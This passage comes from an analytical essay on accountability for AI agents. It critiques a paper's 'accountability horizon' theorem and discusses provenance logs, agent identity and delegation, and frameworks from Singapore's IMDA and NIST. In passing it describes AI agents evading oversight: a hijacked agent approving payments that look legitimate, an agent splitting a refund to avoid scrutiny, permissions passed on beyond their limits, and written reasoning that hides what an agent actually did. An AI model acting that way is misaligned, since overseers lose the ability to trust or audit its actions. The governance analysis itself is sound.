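| Non-vacuity | $\rho_i \geq \tau$ for at least one $i$ | Someone bears a substantial share, above a chosen minimum $\tau$ |
| Completeness | $\sum_i \rho_i = 1$ | The shares add up to the whole |

Without the third axiom, a hundred people could each bear 1% and nobody would have much to answer for.

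### Where the threshold comes from

In their proof, Tibebu and Shemtaga consider an outcome that only the members of one mixed loop can affect. By attributability, nobody outside the loop bears a share of the responsibility. To foresee the outcome, each member has to predict what the agents in the loop will do, which depends partly on beliefs that others can't see. An agent can't fully foresee the outcome either, because it can't fully predict how the others will respond to its output. They conclude that no member's $\kappa_i$ can be higher than $1-\Lambda$.

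If the loop has $n$ members, the foreseeability axiom then limits the total of their shares:

$$\sum_i \rho_i \leq n(1-\Lambda)$$

Completeness requires the total to be 1. This is possible only if $n(1-\Lambda) \geq 1$, which means

$$\Lambda \leq 1 - \frac{1}{n}$$

When $\Lambda$ exceeds a threshold called the "accountability horizon", a fraction $1 - n(1-\Lambda)$ of the responsibility cannot be assigned to any member. Here $n$ is the number of members in the smallest loop that includes both people and agents. The threshold is $1 - 1/n$, or 0.5 for two members, 0.667 for three and 0.9 for ten. The contradiction does not depend on the non-vacuity axiom.

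Tibebu and Shemtaga illustrate the result with invented systems whose smallest mixed loop has three members. The clinical system has five physicians and three agents. A diagnostic model, a treatment recommender and one physician form the loop. The diagnostic model's two scores multiply to $0.30 \times 0.85 = 0.255$ and the recommender's to $0.25 \times 0.70 = 0.175$, so $\Lambda$ is 0.175. The trading system has ten traders and compliance officers and eight agents. In its second version, every agent's autonomy scores have moved a fifth of the way towards 1.

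| System | $\Lambda$ | Highest possible total of the shares | Conclusion in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical | 0.175 | 2.475 | A fair division exists |
| Trading | 0.621 | 1.137 | A fair division exists |
| Trading, more autonomous | 0.700 | 0.900 | A tenth is unassigned |

The trading system's original score is only 0.046 below the threshold. Under the paper's rule for measurement error, an error of 0.023 in each autonomy score would be enough to move it across.

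Tibebu and Shemtaga also generated 3,000 random collectives, each with five people and five agents, and calculated the unassigned fraction. Among collectives with a mixed loop, the fraction was positive in every case above the threshold and zero in every case below. The formula guarantees this result, since $1-n(1-\Lambda)$ is positive exactly when $\Lambda$ is greater than $1-1/n$. They accept that these cases check the model's internal consistency and do not test whether it describes real institutions. Such a test would require measuring autonomy in working systems.

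### The axioms fail without any AI

Suppose a clerk returns a repaired mug to a customer in a thin envelope, knowing there is a 30% chance it will break. The mug breaks, which a proper box would have prevented. Only the clerk affected the outcome, so attributability excludes everyone else and completeness gives her all the responsibility. But the foreseeability axiom limits her share to 30%, which leaves 70% unassigned. Since the case involves no AI agent and no loop, it contradicts Tibebu and Shemtaga's claim that groups without a mixed loop are always governable.

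The same problem affects groups, however autonomous their agents are. Suppose only three members affect a refund, which can reach the right customer on time, reach her late, go to a stranger or never go out. Each member's probabilities for these four outcomes add up to 1, so the three members' probabilities add up to 3. Fully dividing responsibility for every outcome would require a total of at least 1 for each, or 4 altogether, so part of the responsibility for at least one outcome must go unassigned. Merging "late" and "never" into one category would remove this obstacle, even though the refund process would be the same.

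The problem comes from using the probability of a harm to limit someone's share of responsibility for it. Tibebu and Shemtaga cite the legal idea of proportional causation, under which liability should scale with the probability that the defendant's act caused the harm. But that probability concerns the cause of a harm that has already happened. Once the mug has broken, it is practically certain that the thin envelope was to blame. The 30% was the chance beforehand that the mug would break, which matters to whether the clerk was careless, not to how much of the breakage she caused.

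The limit is even less plausible for rare harms. By the Learned Hand test, the manager was careless to leave out a 5p name comparison that would have stopped one refund in 1,000 from going to a stranger. Yet if she could have foreseen only a 1 in 1,000 chance of this happening to a particular refund, the limit would keep her share of the responsibility to 0.1% at most.

Attributability also has a problem when two clerks both approve a bad refund and either approval is enough. The paper measures a member's causal effect by how much the probability of the harm changes when that member acts differently. Neither clerk could have changed the outcome alone, so each clerk's effect is zero and nobody can bear any responsibility. Tibebu and Shemtaga say the axiom draws on the NESS test, which counts an act as a cause if it was a necessary element of some set of conditions sufficient for the harm.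 Both clerks are causes under that test, as they are under Thompson's, so the formula is stricter than the principle it is meant to express.

### Information and prediction

Even if one accepts the axioms, the proof depends on the claim that autonomous agents make outcomes hard to foresee. The argument for this claim is that a member shares little information with the agents and so can give the outcome only a low probability. The low probability doesn't follow, because someone can predict a common outcome without sharing any information with the agents.

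Suppose the refund desk's loop pays 90% of claims. A clerk who doesn't know how the agents reason can still predict that the next claim has about a 0.9 probability of being paid. If the agents were fully autonomous, $\Lambda$ would be 1 and the proof would set her foresight to zero. If three members could each give the outcome a probability of 0.9, the foreseeability axiom would allow their shares to total up to 2.7, so no responsibility would have to go unassigned.

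The paper's appendix contains a bound that avoids this mistake:

$$\kappa_h \leq P + \sqrt{\frac{CI}{2}}$$

where $P$ is the outcome's overall probability and $CI$ measures what the person's information reveals about it. When the information reveals nothing, the person can still predict the outcome with probability $P$. The main theorem uses $1-\Lambda$ instead, without the overall probability, and the threshold depends on that step.

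Most harms are uncommon, so $P$ will often be low, and much of the responsibility may then be unassigned. But the foreseeability axiom would produce a similar gap for a rare accident caused by people alone.

The bound is also doubtful for the simplest loop, a clerk and one agent. The agent's foresight depends on how well it can predict the clerk, but the model gives autonomy scores only to artificial agents, so $\Lambda$ doesn't limit how predictable the clerk is.

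### Below the threshold

According to Tibebu and Shemtaga, a fair division always exists below the threshold. They construct one by giving each member a share in proportion to foresight:

$$\rho_i = \frac{\kappa_i}{\sum_j \kappa_j}$$

These shares add up to 1, but they stay within the foreseeability limit only if the $\kappa$ values total at least 1. If three members each gave the outcome a probability of 0.2, the total would be 0.6 and the formula would give each a third of the responsibility, more than the 0.2 allowed.

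The proof assumes that the total is high enough and cites the NESS test as support. That test concerns what caused a harm and sets no minimum on how well anyone foresaw it. Low autonomy doesn't set a minimum either, since it only raises the upper limit on foresight. The clinical system's shares could total at most 2.475, even if every member foresaw the outcome as well as the bound permits, and the true total could be below 1. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that the clinical system is safe from gaps or that the more autonomous trading system has one.

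### Shares for software

AI agents can also receive shares of the responsibility. In the clinical loop, the physician can bear at most 82.5%, so at least 17.5% must go to software. If the trading loop includes only one trader, that person can bear at most 37.9%. Tibebu and Shemtaga still count both systems as governable because the shares can add up to 100%.

But software can't answer for its share, and *No One to Blame* (2026) argues that any attempt to hold an AI agent to account is therefore incomplete. If only people could hold shares, a loop with $h$ people would need $h(1-\Lambda) \geq 1$, which fails for one person whenever $\Lambda$ is above zero. So the paper's threshold is too lenient for anyone who wants people to answer for the whole outcome, even if its limit on foresight were right.

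Adding members also raises the threshold, which makes it easier to meet. Adding a clerk to a two-member loop raises it from 0.5 to 0.667, because one more person can take a share. In Thompson's problem of many hands, by contrast, each extra participant makes it harder to say who was responsible. A shop that added a clerk to rubber-stamp payments might therefore satisfy the formula but make an investigator's work harder.

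### When the lead moves

The model keeps the arrows fixed within each period of analysis and assumes that each person follows one policy during a decision. Both can change when the lead passes to another member, so each handover may need a new calculation.

Suppose the three-member loop at the refund desk has $\alpha^E = 0.8$ for both agents all day. In the morning the clerk directs most of the work and $\alpha^X$ is 0.3, so $\Lambda$ is 0.24. In the afternoon the agents follow their own policies far more, so $\alpha^X$ rises to 0.9 and $\Lambda$ to 0.72. The day's average $\Lambda$ is 0.48, below the threshold of 0.667, but the afternoon value is above it. If a customer complains, the calculation has to use the values from the time of her claim.

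The length of the period can determine whether there is a loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga suggest that organisations avoid small loops by not letting agents adapt to reviewers' responses within the same decision period. If the fraud agent learns each night from the clerk's corrections, an analysis of one day contains no loop, but an analysis of a week does. Tibebu and Shemtaga leave changing patterns of interaction to future work.

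### Weaker axioms and more openness

Tibebu and Shemtaga anticipate the objection that responsibility needn't add up to exactly 100%. If the shares only have to reach a fraction $\gamma$, the threshold becomes $1-\gamma/n$. For three members and $\gamma = 0.9$, it rises from 0.667 to 0.7, so the more autonomous trading system just passes. They reply that the impossibility still arises, only at a higher threshold, and that accepting a permanent gap is itself a failure of governance. This is a fair reply to someone who weakens completeness alone, but completeness is the most reasonable of the four axioms, and the one that a lone clerk can't satisfy is the foreseeability limit.

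They also consider limiting the group's total share of responsibility by its combined foresight. They argue that the problem would return at a higher level of autonomy, because causal effects in a loop don't add up to the total effect. But effects often don't add up even without a loop. If a safe opens only when two clerks turn their keys, each key makes the whole difference between open and shut, so the two effects total 200%. One can still hold each clerk half responsible.

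A third alternative comes from ethical traditions, such as Ubuntu and Confucian ethics, that treat responsibility as collective. The authors say that the impossibility "dissolves entirely" if only the group as a whole needs a causal link to the outcome, but on their own assumptions the foreseeability axiom would have to become collective as well. They assume that a member with no causal effect has no foresight of the outcome, so that axiom would otherwise still give everyone outside the loop a share of zero. They don't give a full method for assigning responsibility to groups, leaving that to another paper.

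The paper also insists that transparency and audits can't remove the gap at a fixed level of autonomy. This is true mainly because of how it defines autonomy. If a clearer screen lets the clerk follow the agents' reasoning, the agents' epistemic autonomy falls. In the afternoon example, a fall from 0.8 to 0.7 would reduce $\Lambda$ from 0.72 to 0.63, below the threshold, even though the agents still did the same work with the same permissions. A manager would call this better transparency, but the paper counts it as less autonomy.

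### Joint and several liability

Courts have an older way to deal with harm that is hard to divide, called joint and several liability. A claimant can recover the whole loss from any one liable party, but can never recover more than the loss in total. The party that pays can then seek contributions from the others.

Suppose an agent's error costs a customer £9,000, and a court finds the shop, the company that built the refund software and the company that trained the model all liable. It sets their shares at 50%, 30% and 20%. The customer can collect the full £9,000 from the shop, which can then claim £2,700 from the software company and £1,800 from the model's maker. If the software company is bankrupt, the other two companies bear the loss of its £2,700, and the customer keeps her money.

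Tibebu and Shemtaga cite this doctrine both as evidence that the law rejects partial allocation, which supports completeness, and as a precedent for the shared accountability they think highly autonomous systems need. But the doctrine fits their axioms badly. Each defendant is liable to the customer for 100%, so the liabilities total 300%, and a company can owe the full amount for a harm it would have thought unlikely. When courts later set each defendant's contribution, they can weigh how careless it was and how much it contributed to the harm, without capping its share at a forecast probability. Under English law, for example, the contribution must be just and equitable given that party's responsibility for the damage.

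Many US states have restricted the doctrine, partly because a defendant with a small share of the fault can end up paying all the damages. It also applies only when at least one party is liable, so it doesn't help a customer whose loss no one has a legal duty to cover.

The more useful point in the theorem is that loops make the shares harder to estimate. If the clerk's corrections change the fraud agent's scores, and those scores change the payments she sees next, a wrong payment in the tenth round may reflect all three members' earlier choices. To set the companies' contributions, a court would have to work out how the result would have changed if the clerk had corrected fewer claims, or if the fraud agent had ignored her. Under joint and several liability, the customer can recover the full loss from any one of the liable companies before the court works this out.

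## What records are needed to show who led?

A court can work out how a clerk, a shop and its suppliers each contributed to a wrong payment only if someone recorded what they did. Payment software usually keeps a log of lines such as "14:23, user clerk07, refund £240, completed". But if an AI agent uses the clerk's account, the log will contain the same line whether the clerk or the agent chose to make the refund.

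People commonly share their passwords with AI agents, or run agents on their own computers with all their usual permissions, according to NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US government's standards agency. An agent with its own account leaves a clearer trail, but a log entry that names "refund-agent-3" still doesn't show whether the agent followed a clerk's exact instruction or chose the payment itself. Two industry coalitions have asked for records that make this distinction, as Kotz reports in *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*. A hijacked agent with too many permissions could approve payments and still look legitimate in the log, according to Enterprise Security Tech.

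### A record of one payment

In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, published a general model for recording provenance, called PROV. *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013) describes its three basic types. An *entity* is a thing, such as a photograph or a payment order. An *activity* is something that happens over time, such as a review. An *agent* is anyone or anything with some responsibility for an activity, so the clerk, the shop and the software are all agents. The model also defines relations between these types. An activity uses or generates an entity, an agent has a role in an activity, and one agent "acted on behalf of" another.

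Suppose a customer returns a £240 coffee machine, and the manager lets the refund agent pay up to £200 per order without approval. A useful record of the refund might look like this.

| Time | What happens | Who has the lead | What the record keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 9:00 | The manager sets the agent's limits. | Manager | The instruction ("settle returns fairly") and version 3 of the limits |
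| Tuesday 14:02 | The agent checks the claim. | Agent | The order and photograph it used, and its software version |
| 14:05 | The agent passes the claim on. | Nobody until the clerk opens it | The reason (£240 is over the limit) and the message it sent |
| 14:20 | The clerk reviews the claim. | Clerk | A copy of her screen, and the number of other claims waiting (31) |
| 14:22 | The clerk approves the refund and tells the agent to pay. | Passes to the agent | Permission for one payment of £240 to the customer's card, valid until 18:00 |
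| 14:23 | The agent orders the payment, which the bank holds for an hour. | Agent | Who can cancel it (the clerk and the manager) and until when (15:23) |
| 15:23 | The bank sends the money. | Nobody can stop it now | The bank's confirmation |

In PROV's notation, without the times, the review and the payment become:

```
used(review, screen-copy, -)
wasGeneratedBy(approval, review, -)
wasAssociatedWith(review, clerk, limits-v3)
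used(payment, approval, -)
wasAssociatedWith(payment, refund-agent, limits-v3)
actedOnBehalfOf(refund-agent, clerk, payment)
```

PROV calls the limits a *plan*, and an auditor can compare them with what the agent did. The last line names the clerk because the agent paid on her instruction. For the check at 14:02, the same relation would name the manager.

PROV's relations describe only what happened. The clerk and the manager could have cancelled the payment until 15:23, but neither did, so no standard relation covers their power to cancel. The shop has to add a record of that power, because otherwise nobody can tell later how much control they had.

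A chain of "acted on behalf of" records doesn't show how much responsibility each party bears. Moreau and Missier give the example of a student who acts for a supervisor, who acts for a department chair, who acts for a university. All of them bear some responsibility, but a court would still have to apply the liability rules to decide how much.

Who wrote each entry also matters. PROV lets each source put its entries in a separate *bundle*, with its own author and time. Suppose the agent's bundle lists a photograph that the claims software failed to load on the clerk's screen. An auditor can see the conflict by comparing that bundle with the software's. The mistake might never be found if the agent had written the whole record.

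### Why the record will have gaps

In 2014 Jennings and his co-authors noted that researchers generally assumed provenance records would be detailed, accurate and complete. They didn't expect this in human-agent collectives, because people's activities are hard to capture and messages that members send at different times can leave gaps. If the clerk phones the customer about the photograph, the software may record nothing between 14:20 and 14:22. They also warned that people find very detailed records hard to understand.

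Researchers suggested using probabilities to represent uncertainty about what had happened, and collapsing common patterns in a record so that people could read the rest. They also suggested summarising the network of links in a record with a few measurements, from which software could learn to estimate how far to trust a result. They presented these as directions for research and said that no principled method was yet ready for groups of people and AI agents.

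Probabilities could help an auditor choose which claims to re-examine, but they are a poor basis for blame. Even if 80% of clerks who spend two minutes on a claim look at the photograph, that doesn't show that a particular clerk did. Collapsing routine entries can also hide a problem. If an agent splits a £240 refund into three payments of £80, each looks routine by itself.

### Identifying the agent and its permission

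Many copies of one model may run at once, so the model's name doesn't identify which agent acted. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) reports that Chan and co-authors proposed agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. *Provable Authority* (2026) cites a proposal for identifiers that link each running instance to an accountable party. Such an identifier would show who is accountable for an agent, but not who told it what to do.

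*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by South and colleagues, adds proof of permission. The user creates a digital authorisation, which the agent presents to a service such as the shop's payment system. The service can then verify that the agent is an AI, is acting for a particular person, and has permission for the action. The proposal builds on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, existing standards that let people give an app limited access to an account without sharing their password.

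The wording of an authorisation is good evidence of who chose the action, though a valid authorisation doesn't prove it. The clerk's permission for one payment of £240 to one card shows that she chose that refund. If she had signed "refunds up to £250 until Friday", the agent would have chosen each refund. Payment mandates for shopping agents also differ in whether they approve a specific payment or let the agent choose within limits.

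### When an agent delegates to another agent

Suppose the refund agent asks a courier agent to collect the coffee machine. If the refund agent passes on its own authorisation, the courier agent can also make refunds, and its actions will be logged under the refund agent's name. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), therefore recommends that permissions generally not be transferable. As a rule of thumb, people also shouldn't give an agent permissions they don't have themselves.

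The refund agent should instead issue a new, narrower permission, such as one collection from one address. NIST describes a specification in development, Transaction Tokens, that would carry the details of an authorisation along a chain of people and agents and help narrow it at each step. If $P$ is the set of things each member may do, then

$$P_{\text{clerk}} \supseteq P_{\text{refund agent}} \supseteq P_{\text{courier agent}}$$

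Preventing an agent from passing on more authority than it has doesn't limit total spending. A refund agent with permission to pay £240 could give two payment agents permission for £240 each, and together they could pay £480 without either exceeding the original limit. *Provable Authority* proposes checking each transaction against the organisation's own record of who may do what, just before it goes through. The system reserves the amount against both the single-payment limit and the total, then issues a credential that works only once. The first £240 would use up the allowance, so the second request would fail.

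IMDA acknowledges that current identity systems don't work well for agents that create other agents or serve several people with different permissions. Even a complete chain of valid permissions can't show that the instruction reached the last agent intact, because details can get lost in any handover.

### What Singapore asks of firms

The Singapore government launched the framework in January 2026, as MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) announced, and IMDA revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework is voluntary, but firms remain legally accountable for their agents whether or not they follow it, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

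IMDA asks firms to give each agent a unique identity, keep all identities in a central system, and tie each one to a person, a department or a supervising agent. Firms should also record whether an agent acted independently or for a particular user, which the line "user clerk07" leaves out. If an agent is tied only to a department or another agent, an investigator may still find no specific person who has to explain a payment. IMDA partly makes up for this by suggesting duties for each group: senior leaders decide what agents may do, product teams build and monitor them, security teams test them for weaknesses, and users report problems.

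IMDA prefers limits enforced by software to instructions that an agent might ignore. It recommends human approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions and when an agent behaves unusually, and suggests that users could add their own checkpoints. If the agent can't reach a supervisor, the system should refuse the action. By contrast, the office agent Friday's time-out let it cancel meetings when no one responded.

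In an account included in the framework, Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, describes using an agent for its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a credential that lists the employee records the agent may use, the rules for expenses and the maximum total transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential, blocks any that break its limits, and records each step in a log that is meant to be tamper-proof. The record therefore shows that the director set the limits and the agent led within them. Terminal 3 gives no figures for errors or blocked actions, and the hardware would enforce a limit even if the director had set it wrongly.

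Another company, Dayos, lets an agent handle minor, fully reversible support tickets, such as password resets, without an engineer. These make up 60% of its tickets. The agent records its reasoning and a confidence score for each action, and a reviewer checks a selection of these records every two weeks. But IMDA warns that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions, so the reviewer should compare the reasoning with what the agent did to the account.

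### Standards for agent identity

Official work in the United States is at an early stage. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft that NIST published in February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to make agents' logs tamper-proof and how to tie an agent's actions to a person's authorisation. They propose a project to demonstrate existing standards, including OAuth, inside organisations. The project would at first exclude agents from untrusted outside sources, such as a customer's shopping agent.

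*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a talk in November, reported over 600 formal responses to the draft but still called the project "planned". NIST's cybersecurity centre was also still inviting comments that month on its page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (NCCoE), which now uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", to mean AI. NIST thinks existing standards can already meet many needs inside firms, but consumer agents are harder. If a customer gives an agent her password, the shop may not be able to tell the agent from the customer. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops alternatives to passwords, has begun work on credentials that would link an agent to its user.

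The OpenID Foundation, an international identity standards body, has a group on identity management for AI that sent NIST its views on agent security in March (*Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026)). The EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically. For remote biometric identification, the log must also identify the people who verified a match. The Act doesn't set up a general system of agent identifiers.

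### What the records cost

A record detailed enough to show who led also shows how people work. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers overrule an agent and how quickly they respond, since few corrections or very fast replies may indicate rubber-stamping. An employer could use the same figures to rank clerks by speed, and a clerk who knows about them can appear careful by leaving each claim open for two minutes before clicking. Jennings and his co-authors worried that people are often unaware of the data that systems collect about them and can't control or withdraw it. A shop could record response times for only a sample of claims and let clerks see their own records. If the manager blames a clerk for a mistake, the entry showing 31 other claims waiting may be her best defence.

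The record also duplicates customers' data, because the copy of the clerk's screen may include an address and part of a card number. The shop could log a digital fingerprint of the image, a short code that would no longer match if someone altered the image, and store the image separately for a limited time. But once the shop deletes the image, the fingerprint can't show what the clerk saw. Terminal 3 reduces the risk another way, by giving its payroll agent reference numbers instead of salaries and bank details.

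The volume of records is also a problem. If a desk handles 400 claims a day and each produces 20 entries, an auditor spending five seconds on each entry would need about 11 hours to read one day's record. Checking a random sample and any unusual claims takes much less time, but someone has to decide beforehand what counts as unusual.

Even a complete record may show that someone approved an action without showing whether they considered it. For example, Tencent's coding agent asks before it runs a command, but one approval can cover that command permanently within a project. If the log marks the command "approved" six months later, the user may not have thought about it since first approving it.

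NIST warns that people who get too many requests learn to click "allow" by reflex, which undermines the accountability approvals are supposed to provide. The copy of the clerk's screen shows that the photograph was displayed, but not that she looked at it. She had the lead at that step either way, but if she didn't look, the agent had the real authority. IMDA suggests that firms could require a written reason for high-risk approvals, though a clerk can paste the same sentence every time or ask an agent to write it. Putting known errors among the claims she reviews would better show how reliable her approvals are.
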